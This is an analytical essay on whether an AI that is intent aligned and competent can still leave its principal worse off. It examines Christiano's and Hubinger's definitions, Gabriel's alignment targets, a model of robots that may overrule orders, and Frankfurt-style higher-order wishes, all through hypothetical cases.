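# How an AI that faithfully and competently serves its principal can still leave that principal worse off

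## Intent alignment, competence and the claim that together they are enough

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act as people want them to. They often divide this work into two jobs. The first is to build an AI that tries to do what its principal, the person it acts for, wants. The second is to make that AI competent enough to succeed. Some researchers hold that an AI with both qualities will not act badly.

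The following case seems to count against the claim that intent alignment and competence are together enough. A woman asks her AI assistant to sell her house and put the money into her brother's restaurant. The assistant asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. It finds a buyer at a good price, draws up a sound contract with the brother and transfers the money on the day she named. Fourteen months later the restaurant closes, and she has neither a house nor savings. The assistant understood her correctly, did each step well and had no aims of its own. She is still worse off, in the sense that her life goes less well than it would have if the assistant had not acted.

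The case may refute the view, or it may only show that the view is badly worded. The answer depends on what it means for an AI to try to do what she wants, which alignment researchers have defined in two quite different ways.

### Christiano's definition

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, called an AI A aligned with a human H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is now called intent alignment. Christiano repeated the definition in nearly the same words in 2021 on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP.

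Christiano meant the definition de dicto, not de re. Suppose H prefers oranges, but A believes H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some. Read de re ("about the thing"), the sentence "A is trying to do what H wants" is false, because H wants oranges and A is not trying to get any. Read de dicto ("about what is said"), it is true, because A is trying to do whatever H wants but has guessed wrong about what that is. Christiano counts this A as aligned. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), explains that such an AI must act on something like a hypothesis about what H wants, and that merely sharing H's tastes would not be enough. He suspects that people sometimes overlook this difference.

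The definition also covers only what H wants A to do, not everything H cares about. Carlsmith notes that a house-cleaning robot presumably does not need to know its owner's preferences about politics or romantic partners. The distinction matters in the restaurant case. The woman no doubt wants a secure old age, and an assistant that quietly sabotaged the sale might serve that goal, but it would not be doing what she wants it to do.

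Alignment in Christiano's sense does not include knowledge or ability. He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an AI can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, know H too little to see that H would mind it, or even build a second, unaligned AI by accident. Teaching it more would make it better at its job without making it any more aligned. It decides whether to ask "apples or oranges?" by weighing how much the choice matters to H against how annoying the question would be, and it can get that wrong too. Kenton and colleagues likewise write in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) that intent alignment does not require perfect behaviour.

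The mistakes therefore count as failures of competence. *Alignment of Language Agents* credits Christiano and another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, with this "intent-competence" division of the problem. Wei Dai, who argued with both of them online after the definition appeared, thought the division misclassified some of the most urgent work. It treated helping people understand their own values, and protecting those values from manipulation, as matters of competence, which made them look less urgent than he believed they were.

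If A tries to do what H wants, and A succeeds at what it tries, then A does what H wants. To conclude that A does nothing bad, we must also assume that doing what H wants is never bad. The apples example doesn't test this assumption, because A got H's wish wrong and a more competent A would have come home with oranges. In the restaurant case, the assistant got the wish right, and the assumption looks false.

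Christiano does not seem to rely on the premise himself. In the conversation with Filan, he named risks from AI that lie outside alignment. The kind that scared him most was that humanity's long deliberation about what it wants could go wrong once machines do much of the thinking. He asked, "Are we happy with the people we become?" A society whose deliberation had gone wrong would by then be content with the result, and there would be no one outside it to call for a second try.

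### Hubinger's definitions

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, stated explicitly in 2020 that intent alignment and competence are together enough. He arranged the field's main concepts in a diagram whose arrows stand for logical implication. Three of the terms he defined matter here.

An agent is impact aligned if it does not take actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. Its behavioural objective is the goal that an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. The agent is capability robust if it performs well on that objective, even in situations unlike its training. It is intent aligned if the optimal policy for that objective is impact aligned. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation. Hubinger uses "optimal policy" to mean, roughly, how the agent would behave if it never made a mistake in pursuing its objective.

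One arrow in the diagram leads from intent alignment and capability robustness, taken together, to impact alignment. This is the sufficiency claim. On Hubinger's definitions it needs very little argument. Call the agent's objective r, its actual policy π and the optimal policy for r π\*. Then:

- Intent alignment: π\* takes no action that we would judge bad.
- Capability robustness: π does well on r, including in new situations.
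- Impact alignment: π takes no action that we would judge bad.

If "does well" means that π acts as π\* would act, the third line follows directly from the first. If it means only that π scores nearly as high as π\*, the inference can fail, because an agent could do one terrible thing that r hardly penalises and lose very little score. Hubinger did not say how well an agent must do. A critic of his definitions pointed out that no agent can do well in every conceivable environment, so the definition must rest on an unstated assumption about the environments the agent will meet. These are gaps in the notion of competence, and if they were closed, no event could count against the claim.

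If the assistant's objective in the restaurant case is to carry out the woman's confirmed wishes, the optimal policy is to sell the house. If we judge the sale to be a bad action, that policy is not impact aligned, so under Hubinger's definition the assistant was never intent aligned, however devoted it was. The same reasoning applies to any other case in which an AI competently serves a wish and we judge the action bad. Such a case can disprove the sufficiency claim under Christiano's definition, but under Hubinger's it can only show that the AI was not intent aligned.

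That protection makes the definition harder to apply. To know that an AI is intent aligned in Hubinger's sense, one must know what a flawless version of it would do, and whether we would judge any of it bad. An earlier wording of his definition asked only that the objective be aligned with humans, and a reader wondered what this meant for a robot whose objective is to beat someone at chess. A weak robot makes good moves, while a much stronger one might work out how to drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger's final wording considers the optimal policy, so if the best way to win includes drugging the tea, neither robot is intent aligned. Carlsmith, who cites Hubinger's definition next to Christiano's, doubts that there is generally a fact about what an arbitrarily capable version of a given agent would do. He is sceptical that there is a single "omnipotent Joe", and even more sceptical that there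 is a single omnipotent Coca-Cola Company. He would rather ask what behaviour results from a particular process for making the system more capable. If he is right, there is no fact about whether some agents are intent aligned in Hubinger's sense.

Neither man's usage has become standard. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that people use "AI alignment" for several incompatible ideals. Under the ideal they call Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. This definition does not separate motive from competence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a practical reason for leaving motive out: scientists still do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if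 any, so much of the research aims only to ensure that "AI behaves as intended". The restaurant assistant meets that standard, at least if the intention in question is the woman's, but meeting it did not protect her.

Intent alignment here means Christiano's version unless Hubinger's is named. The claim that intent alignment and competence are together enough could turn out to be false only on Christiano's version, so that is the version worth testing.

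### What "what H wants" may refer to

Christiano admitted that his definition was very imprecise, and he thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more troublesome than "trying". In the most useful breakdown of that phrase, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI might align with, thinking mainly of one person and one agent. The verdict on the restaurant case depends on which of the six one chooses.

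| Target | The AI does... | Did the assistant do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | Yes |
| Expressed intentions | what I mean it to do | Yes. She meant what she said. |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour shows I prefer | Unclear. She confirmed the sale, but a lifetime of careful saving might point the other way. |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | Only if she would still have gone ahead after a hard look at the restaurant's accounts |
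| Interest or wellbeing | what is best for me, objectively speaking | Almost certainly not |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Perhaps, if she puts loyalty to family above money |

Gabriel finds a problem with every target on the list. Instructions fail when they are taken too literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and that is exactly what happened. In the game CoastRunners, an agent trained to get a high score drove its boat in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Aligning an AI with a person's intentions instead fixes this problem, but people can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful.

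Behaviour is no more reliable a guide. People choose things that hurt them because they do not know the effects, because they are addicted, or because they give far too little weight to the future. They also adapt to deprivation and come to want less than they otherwise would. Many different goals could make the same observed behaviour optimal, so an AI cannot infer its principal's goals from behaviour alone. Behaviour in ordinary life also reveals little about what someone would want in an emergency, when knowing this may matter most.

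Serving a person's informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, would not necessarily protect them from harm. Gabriel, drawing on Hume, argues that someone can know all the facts and choose efficient means to any end, including one that destroys them. The woman might study the accounts, see that the restaurant will probably fail, and still want to stake her house on her brother. The harm is ruled out by definition only if the AI's target is her interest or wellbeing, and it is doubtful that this is still a matter of what she *wants*. Gabriel's own objection to the wellbeing target is moral: the AI ought not to steal, even if stealing is in a person's interest.

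Carroll and colleagues note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that the AI literature often confuses the six targets. This makes it easy to defend the sufficiency claim for one target and then apply it to another. In practice, training tends to aim at targets low on the list. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), current methods rely heavily on short-term signals of what pleased the user at the time, such as conversational ratings and pairwise comparisons of answers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient. Gabriel and a co-author had already argued more generally in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and that an AI that promotes them in that condition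 will bring about bad outcomes.

Dai put almost exactly this problem to Christiano in 2018. If H misunderstands H's own true values, and so wants A to do something harmful, then A can do the harm and still count as aligned under Christiano's definition. Christiano answered that he had never meant "want" so narrowly, and that he used it for an idealisation that is hard to define. He thought ordinary English partly supports this use, since we say that a helper has made a mistake if the helper overlooks a consideration that would have completely changed our minds. His definition therefore belongs somewhere around informed preferences. But he did not say how far the idealising should go, and the verdict in the restaurant case depends on that.

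### Four ways to meet a counterexample

Write I for intent alignment, C for capability robustness and G for impact alignment. The sufficiency claim is then

I ∧ C → G

that is, if I and C both hold, G holds. A counterexample is a case in which I and C hold and G does not. Someone who wants to keep the claim, or as much of it as possible, can do one of four things.

- Strengthen I, so that the AI in the case turns out not to have been intent aligned.
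- Strengthen C, so that it turns out not to have been competent.
- Weaken G, so that what it did turns out not to have been a bad action.
- Accept the counterexample and add a further condition X, so that the claim becomes I ∧ C ∧ X → G.

Strengthening I means saying that the woman did not want the sale in the relevant sense. Christiano's answer to Dai does this, as does the reply that she also had a higher-order wish, about how the assistant should serve her other wishes, which ruled out helping her into ruin. An AI can err by reading too little or too much into what its principal wants. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes how an assistant that maximises what users express will reinforce momentary impulses that they later reject, while one that tries to infer their "true" values without principled constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto them.

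Strengthening C means saying that a competent assistant would have known more about restaurants, or about the brother, and would have spoken up. This fits Christiano's way of sorting mistakes, but C can be made too strong. Hubinger's critic asked about a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, and could not see how this person lacks capability robustness. If the answer is that competence includes foreseeing every bad result, then C already contains most of G and the claim is again nearly empty. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, saw the opposite danger. She argued that unless we assume something definite about what an agent knows, an agent that sincerely aims at what the user truly wants can do anything, and any disaster it causes can be explained as an innocent mistake.

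The defender who weakens G grants that the woman is worse off but denies that the assistant did anything bad, because the house was hers to risk. G is a claim about how we would judge the AI's actions, and an action can leave someone worse off without anyone blaming whoever carried it out. The judgment then depends largely on whose intentions set the standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the developer's. It defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake as an AI not knowing that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend. The paper deals with harms on the scale of humanity, but Shah and colleagues mean the categories to apply to AI harms generally. Suppose the assistant foresaw that the restaurant would probably fail, and its developer had intended it to carry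 out any lawful request that a user confirmed. Then the woman's loss is neither misalignment nor a mistake. It also doesn't fit the paper's other two categories, which cover malicious users and harms from the interaction of many parties. Shah and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive.

Of the four moves, only adding a condition concedes a gap in the claim, while the other three repair its wording. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) openly concedes this gap. It treats agency as something people need to live well, and argues that intent-aligned systems can still wear it down, even when they are truthful and do not coerce anyone. As a remedy, it proposes a separate line of research on preserving agency. Other candidates for the added condition include corrigibility, the disposition to keep the principal informed and able to correct or stop the AI.

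Logically, there is little difference between repairing a definition and adding a condition. "I and C and X imply G" is equivalent to "I-with-X and C imply G", so anyone can fold a missing condition into the definition of intent alignment. The difference matters when someone has to build the AI. Suppose a developer has made a competent AI that tries to do what its principal wants, in the sense those words had before anyone thought of the restaurant. If that AI would protect the woman without further work, the defenders were right about the substance and careless about the wording. If the developer would still have to find out what X is and train for it separately, the original claim left out a condition, even if the result is called "intent alignment".

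## Wishes based on mistakes, and whether a competent AI would catch them

The woman in the restaurant case may have known exactly what she was risking, but many people who give an order that harms them do not. They want the thing only because they are mistaken about something, and an AI that faithfully carries out the order acts on their mistake. In many of these cases, defenders of the sufficiency claim can fairly reply that a competent AI would have spotted the mistake. How well that reply works depends on the kind of mistake.

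### Three kinds of mistake

A person can be wrong about the facts. For example, a man asks his assistant to book a hall for 12 June for his daughter's wedding, but he has misremembered the month and the wedding is on 12 July. The hall costs $20,000 and gives no refunds.

A person can also see the situation correctly but be wrong about how to get what they want. A woman notices that her houseplant is drooping and tells her automatic watering system to double the water, but the plant is drooping because too much water is already rotting its roots. Strictly speaking, this is also a false belief, but it is harder to catch. The wedding date is probably in an email somewhere, whereas to catch the watering mistake, an AI has to work out what the woman is trying to achieve and predict that her method won't achieve it.

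A person can be short-sighted about their own later interests without believing anything false. A man of 25 asks his assistant to stop his pension contributions so that he can lease a better car. He knows what the pension would pay him at 67 and what stopping will cost, but he cares very little today about his life at that age. Whether this is a mistake is debatable. If "what he wants" means what he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well, the answer depends on whether reasoning well includes caring about one's old age, and theories of wellbeing differ on this.

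### The competence reply

According to the competence reply, a competent AI would notice the mistake and point it out. If the father loses 20,000 dollars because his assistant didn't notice the wrong date, the assistant lacked some knowledge or judgment that a better one would have had. If it noticed and kept quiet, it is hard to describe it as trying to do what he wants. Either way, the assistant fails one of the two conditions, so the case doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, which covers only AIs that meet both.

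In an online debate about how much an AI must know of human values, one defender of intent alignment said an intent-aligned AI would behave like a well-motivated personal assistant. It would lay out the options, give true and useful information about their consequences, and then go with the person's decision. The defender expected that cases where a very competent AI fails because it does not fully understand human values would be rare, be solved by deferring to the person, or not matter much.

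This works well for the wedding and the houseplant. An assistant that can read the father's email should find the invitation, and one that can read a moisture sensor should detect that the soil is soaked. Once told, the father and the plant's owner will almost certainly change their orders, because they never wanted an empty hall or a dead plant.

A warning works less well for the pension, because it corrects someone by giving them information, which the young man already has. The assistant could try to make his old age more vivid to him, or raise the matter again every month. But then it would be trying to change what he cares about, which is closer to paternalism than to catching an error.

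### What a question is worth

An AI can rarely be certain that an order is mistaken, so it needs some rule for when to speak up. Christiano's rule is to weigh the importance of the choice against the annoyance of the question. When the stakes are high, the comparison is very lopsided. Suppose that booking the wrong date costs the father 20,000 dollars and that a question costs him 50, which is a generous price for a minute's interruption. Let p be the chance that the order is mistaken. Asking saves him 20,000 × p on average, so it pays when

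p > 50 / 20,000 = 0.25%

An assistant that asked about 400 such bookings would break even if it caught one mistake. For a 10-dollar order, the same question would not be worth asking even if the order were certain to be wrong, so a competent AI will not ask about everything.

The calculation assumes that the question always brings the mistake to light. Often it won't. If the assistant asks the father "Are you sure?", he will say yes, because he *is* sure. Let q be the chance that the question exposes a mistake when there is one. Asking then pays when p > 50 / (20,000 × q), and the threshold rises quickly as q falls:

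| Chance that the question exposes the mistake | Asking pays if the chance of a mistake exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 25% |

What the AI asks therefore matters as much as whether it asks. "The invitation says 12 July. Shall I book June anyway?" has a q close to 100%. The restaurant assistant only asked the woman whether she was sure, which protects people from little more than slips of the tongue.

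Questions can also do harm. Suppose a question makes people nervous enough to drop one sound order in a hundred, and each dropped order loses them 5,000 dollars. That adds about 50 dollars to the average cost of asking and roughly doubles the original threshold, to 0.5%, which is still low. A bigger worry is that people who are constantly asked questions stop reading them, which lowers q for every question, including the one about the wedding.

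The rule also depends on the AI's estimate of p. If the real chance of a mistake is 20% but the estimate is 0.1%, the AI will not ask, because not asking is the right choice given that estimate.

### A robot that may overrule its owner

An AI that suspects a mistake could also do what it thinks the person really wants without asking. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out mathematically when this serves the person better than obedience. In one of its examples, a self-driving car should give up control when its owner takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

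In their model, a human H gives a robot R an order at each step, and R decides whether to follow it. Both aim to satisfy H's preferences as well as possible. Only H knows these preferences, but R can learn about them from H's orders. Each action has features, and H's preferences are a list of weights, θ, that set how much each feature is worth to H. The value of an action is the weighted sum of its features.

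H sometimes orders the wrong thing. The chance that H orders an action a is proportional to

exp(value of a / β)

where β measures how erratic H is. When β is close to zero, H nearly always orders the best action. When β is very large, H orders at random.

Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates its owner's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the best action by that estimate. They prove that the best possible robot is of the second type, and that on average it never does worse than the obedient one. This is because it picks the action with the highest expected value given everything it has seen, and following the order is always an option, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. It behaves exactly like the obedient robot if and only if the owner never errs. In the long run it learns the owner's preferences and follows orders only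 when they are optimal. A more erratic owner eventually gains more from such a robot but has to wait longer, because erratic orders are poor evidence of what the owner prefers.

This supports the sufficiency claim by showing that serving a fallible person's preferences well is different from doing what they say. A defender of the claim can therefore fairly object to any supposed counterexample in which the AI merely follows orders.

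But the result assumes that the robot has the right model of its owner. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models, using ten actions and ten features. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than if it had always obeyed. When the model lacked features that the owner cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed.

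One of the paper's small examples shows why. Three actions are each scored on two features, with scores of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle action the single best one, so an inferring robot never carries out an order for it. Suppose the actions are booking different hotel rooms, and the features are size and view. The owner asks for the middle room because the top-scoring room costs four times as much as either of the others. The robot's model leaves out price, so the robot concludes that the order must be a mistake and books the top-scoring room.

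It is unclear whether this robot is still trying to do what its owner wants. Kosoy raised the same difficulty about robots that learn preferences from behaviour. If such a robot's assumptions about people are poor enough, it may infer entirely the wrong goal, and she asked when it stops being wrong about what the user wants and starts pursuing something unrelated. On Christiano's definition, the booking robot is aligned but incompetent, and its owner still pays for the suite.

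Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard for a robot that estimates θ by picking the weights that make the orders it has seen most likely, with no prior assumptions about what people tend to want. Such a robot follows its first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best one, which allows it to test its own model. It obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen the same action if that one order were its only evidence. If its choices often differ from the orders, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Estimating θ this way also means that a wrong guess about how erratic the owner is does not change what the robot does.

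The paper recommends aiming in the long term for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and erring on the side of obedience in the meantime. That is sensible, but a more obedient AI will also carry out more of its principal's mistakes.

Two features of the model limit what it can show about mistaken wishes. First, the robot can only obey or act on its own judgment. It cannot ask a question or give a warning, but the competence reply relies on an AI that can. Second, H's errors in the model are random, and large ones are rare. With β at 2, the value used in the simulations, an H who chooses between two actions picks the worse one about 38% of the time when the difference is 1 unit, about 5% of the time when it is 6, and about once in 22,000 times when it is 20. The father's mistake, by contrast, is large, and he will make it every time until someone corrects him.

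False beliefs cause a worse problem, because they produce consistent orders. Suppose a man wrongly believes his town's tap water is unsafe and orders bottled water every day. Random errors would average out over time, but this one doesn't. A robot built on the model would become more and more confident that he values bottled water for its own sake, and would go on buying it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people don't err at random, and cite earlier work by Owain Evans and others that models people as inconsistent over time and possibly holding false beliefs. To catch the mistake, a robot would have to consider that the man might want safe water and be wrong about the tap.

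### When the principal hears the warning and insists

Now suppose the assistant does everything right. It finds the invitation and tells the father that the wedding is in July, but he replies, "No, it's June. Book it."

He may think that the invitation has a misprint and trust his own memory instead, in which case the warning has failed to correct his mistake. Or he may know something that the assistant does not, for instance that the couple moved the date last night. The assistant may not be able to tell which is true. A competent assistant would ask why he is so sure or suggest that he call his daughter, but at some point it has to book the hall or refuse.

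The competence reply does not settle whether the assistant then books the hall or refuses. The defender who compared the AI to a personal assistant would want it to follow the person's decision once the person understands the consequences. The robot described by Milli and colleagues, which infers what a person wants, would act on its own estimate and might well refuse. If the assistant books the hall and the father was wrong, he has lost 20,000 dollars through an AI that understood him, caught his mistake and told him about it. Nobody can blame that loss on incompetence. One can still argue that the loss is his own responsibility and does not count against the AI, but that is a different defence.

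### When the AI makes the same mistake

The competence reply depends on the AI knowing better than its principal. It may not, sometimes because its information came from the principal. The father's assistant might check his calendar and take the entry there as confirmation, even though he typed "wedding" under 12 June himself. A more competent assistant would be careful enough to look for a source that did not depend on his memory, so the reply covers this case.

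In response to Hubinger's *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020), a critic raised a harder case, in which a well-meaning AI researcher unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. Her aims seem good, so if the sufficiency claim is true, she must lack capability robustness. Yet she may be brilliant at her work, and just as good at problems that are new to her.

Under Hubinger's definitions, whether she is capability robust depends on her behavioural objective, the goal that an ideal observer would infer from what she does. If her goal is to build a powerful and useful system, she performs superbly and is capability robust. But the best way to reach that goal may also produce something dangerous, in which case she was never intent aligned. If her goal is to make people's lives better, she may well be intent aligned, but she performs terribly and is not capability robust. Neither reading contradicts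 the sufficiency claim.

It is much less clear how the observer could tell which reading is right, since both goals fit most of what she does. To see that she meant well, the observer would have to know that she believed her system was safe. An observer who ignored her beliefs and assumed that she chose effective means to her ends would conclude that she wanted to build a dangerous AI. The robot that concludes that a man loves bottled water makes the same mistake.

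Christiano's definition avoids this problem because it depends directly on her motives, which are good. Her failure must then be one of competence. If colleagues had published clear warnings about her method and she never read them, she was careless, and the competence reply explains her failure. But suppose nobody had evidence of the danger, and she ran every test that anyone knew how to run. If competence means making the best possible use of the available evidence, she was competent. She also meant well, and the result was still a disaster, so the sufficiency claim is false. A defender can avoid this by requiring her to be right whatever the evidence, but then the claim holds only for agents that never lack evidence they need, and no real AI will be one of them.

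An ordinary principal can be in the same position. A man asks his assistant to have his loft insulated with a material that every authority of the day calls safe. The assistant reads the studies and agrees. Twenty years later, researchers find that the fibres cause lung disease. The assistant had put the chance of a mistake far below any sensible threshold for checking with him. Checking would not have helped, because the man would have said yes for the same reasons the assistant had. He was harmed without warning, and it is hard to point to anything the assistant did incompetently.

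The defender of intent alignment in the online debate came close to conceding this. A sceptic had asked what would protect people from messages written to persuade them of false philosophical views. The defender suggested that an AI could point out that a message was one-sided and offer the counterarguments. The defender accepted that the user would have no protection if the message also convinced the AI, but saw no particular reason to expect that. The sceptic replied that people also fall for bad counterarguments, so an AI could give the same warning about almost any message, true or false, and the warning would be of little help.

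How often an AI shares its principal's mistakes is an empirical question. A well-informed assistant will share fewer of them than a human adviser would. But the mistakes it does share are likely to be ones that nearly everyone makes, so few other people could correct them for the principal.

### When nobody can find out in time

Sometimes the AI knows that it can't tell whether its principal is mistaken. Suppose a woman has until noon on Friday to accept a job in another city. She believes the company is in good health, and the accounts that would settle the matter don't come out until Monday. Her assistant can quickly tell her this, but it can't check her belief before the deadline.

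This changes the arithmetic, because the cost of finding out is no longer 50 dollars. It is the job. Suppose the job is worth 30,000 dollars to her if the company is sound, and that moving for a company that then fails would cost her 20,000. Letting the offer lapse pays only if

20,000 × p > 30,000 × (1 − p)

that is, if the chance p that the company is failing exceeds 60%. Below that she should take the job, and so the right advice can be to act on a belief that has an even chance of being false.

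Under the defender's rule for time pressure, an AI that cannot reach its principal should take its best guess at what the person would prefer. The defender assumed that this would not come up often. Here the assistant can easily reach the woman, but nothing she could tell it would help, because she doesn't have the accounts either. Short deadlines like hers are common in hiring, medicine and house sales. If she accepts and the company fails, her assistant will have left a false belief uncorrected, but on Friday it could only have told her that she was taking a gamble.

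## The reply that every principal also wishes not to be harmed

The restaurant assistant did what the woman asked, and may have done it competently. A defender of the sufficiency claim can still argue that she also wanted not to be ruined. People seldom mention this wish when they give an order because they take it for granted, much as a diner who orders fish doesn't add that it should not be poisonous. On this view, an assistant that carries out the order but ignores the unspoken wish has done only part of what she wanted.

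The argument has four premises:

1. Every principal has a standing wish not to be made worse off.
2. This wish is part of what the principal wants the AI to do.
3. An AI that carries out a request that makes its principal worse off acts against this wish.
4. An AI that acts against what its principal wants it to do is not intent aligned.

It follows that the restaurant assistant was never intent aligned, so the case is not a counterexample. If the argument works, the same is true of every case in which an AI harms its principal by serving them, regardless of the details. But whether each premise holds depends on those details.

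### Wishes about one's own wishes

The argument depends on a higher-order wish, one about how the assistant should treat the woman's other wishes. The best-known account of such wishes is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as a smoker's desire to stop wanting cigarettes. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves them to act, and a "second-order volition" as wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

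Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One craves the drug but also wants to resist it, and he wants that second desire to win. The other has the same craving and doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt calls the indifferent addict a wanton, and he counts animals and young children as wantons too. In his view, having second-order volitions is what makes someone a person.

The idea also applies to assistants. An assistant can act on a person's desires without any effort from her, so she has reason to care which ones it acts on. Suppose a woman has spent a month telling her assistant about her efforts to quit smoking, and at eleven one night she tells it to order a carton of cigarettes. If it orders them without comment, it acts on a desire that she doesn't want anyone, including herself, to act on. We can reasonably say that it did not do what she wanted, even though she explicitly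 asked for it.

Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which introduced his definition, gives this reading some support. Its rule for when an AI should ask a question already takes account of some wishes about how the AI should handle other wishes, such as the wish not to be pestered.

### People who do not have the wish

If Frankfurt is right, every person has some second-order volitions, but these need not include a wish not to be helped into harm. A timid man may want his assistant to act on his rare bold impulses before he can talk himself out of them. Another man, who has spent his life among anxious relatives, may tell his assistant to carry out his orders without raising concerns. Both have a higher-order wish about how the assistant should serve them, but it is a wish for less protection.

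Other people knowingly accept harm for someone else's sake. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger expects pain, weeks of recovery and some risk to her health. Whether donating makes her worse off overall depends on what makes a life go well, but she would want the assistant to book the operation even if she were certain it would make her worse off.

The defender can respond that every principal has a narrower wish, not to be made worse off unless they have knowingly chosen it. This is much more plausible and fits the kidney donor, but it no longer helps the defender in the restaurant case. If the woman studied the accounts, understood that she would probably lose her house and chose to back her brother anyway, the sale does not violate the narrower wish.

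A person can also want to avoid a harm without wanting an assistant to prevent it. A man who wants to lose weight may not want the waiter to refuse him dessert, because he may think that his weight is his own business and that the waiter's job is to bring what he orders. Christiano's definition covers only what H wants the AI to do, so the reply works only if H wants the AI to prevent the harm in question, and fewer people want that than want to avoid the harm.

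### Harm that the AI did not expect

An intent-aligned assistant can still harm a principal who does wish not to be harmed and wants the assistant to act on that wish. The assistant that had the loft insulated was trying to keep its principal safe, but it failed because nobody knew that the fibres were dangerous. Christiano counts an AI that makes honest errors as aligned, and an AI makes an honest error when it overlooks its principal's standing wish or misjudges how much weight the principal gives it.

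In a discussion with Wei Dai before he wrote the post, Christiano said he would not call an AI aligned if it secretly plotted to kill everyone. The secrecy matters because it shows that the AI knows people don't want it to carry out the plan. But Christiano thought that any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow for the possibility that an AI kills everyone by mistake while trying to do what people want.

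The argument from the standing wish therefore applies only when an AI at least suspects that its principal would object. Otherwise, the defender can show at most that the AI was incompetent, and even that was hard to show in the loft case.

### When the two wishes conflict

Suppose the restaurant assistant did foresee the loss, and the woman did want it to protect her from ruin. She also wanted it to sell the house. No assistant could have done both, so acting against one of her wishes does not show that it wasn't trying to do what she wanted. Something has to determine which wish has authority.

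A higher-order wish does not take priority just because it is higher, since people can have wishes about those too. The woman may think that she has always been too cautious with money where her family is concerned, and wish that she cared less about protecting herself. That third-order wish would count in favour of the sale. Nothing guarantees that the series stops, or that it stops at a protective wish.

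As the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes them, Frankfurt's early articles dealt with the relation between an addict's first-order desires and higher-order volitions. In the later ones, Frankfurt raised a similar question about the higher-order elements themselves, since having the will one wants depends on identifying wholeheartedly with some of them rather than others. If that is right, the assistant has to find out which wish the woman identifies with, because it can't tell this just from knowing that one wish is about the other.

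### Ulysses contracts

Sometimes people decide in advance which of their wishes others should follow. Ulysses ordered his men to ignore his commands while they sailed past the sirens, and an agreement of this kind is now called a Ulysses contract. *Binding the Self* (2023) defines this as an agreement in which A gets B to commit to later holding her to her present intentions, and to ignoring any attempt she makes to withdraw her authorisation.

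Such contracts can go wrong whether the earlier or the later wish prevails. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) describes a psychiatric patient, J.S., who signed consent forms to try an experimental drug. He first had to stop all his medication, including the antipsychotic Prolixin. He became psychotic again and refused the new drug. The research unit's lawyers decided that his earlier consent did not override his refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his usual medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

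J.S. is a useful test because he had tried to make the riskier wish binding, by asking to take an experimental drug that could have hurt him. Someone who thinks the lawyers should have upheld his consent cannot be relying on the principle that the safer wish has authority.

Philosophers and medical ethicists have proposed other grounds. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, argue that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who refuses treatment may pass the usual test for making decisions and still be less competent than when he signed the contract. This argument is most useful when illness has impaired the patient's judgment. *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (2008) takes up the harder question of how anyone could justify enforcing the contract against a competent refusal, which others normally have a duty to respect. *Ulysses Arrangements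 in Psychiatric Treatment* calls agreements that would override even a competent change of mind "competence-insensitive".

*Binding the Self* offers a more general test. A's earlier will has authority over her later will only if it better expresses the values that can still be attributed to her at the later time. Coming first does not give it authority, and neither does being a wish about later wishes.

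These ideas apply to AI assistants with little change. Matthé Scholten of Ruhr-Universität Bochum points out that the threshold for compulsory psychiatric treatment is high, and that before reaching it people often suffer social and financial damage they later regret. For example, someone with bipolar disorder may spend a great deal of money during a manic episode. A self-binding directive lets the person specify in advance which changes in behaviour should lead to treatment. A man with this condition might tell his assistant in March to block any purchase over 500 dollars whenever he has slept less than four hours for three nights running. If he orders a sports car in June after three such nights, his own earlier instruction gives the assistant good reason to refuse.

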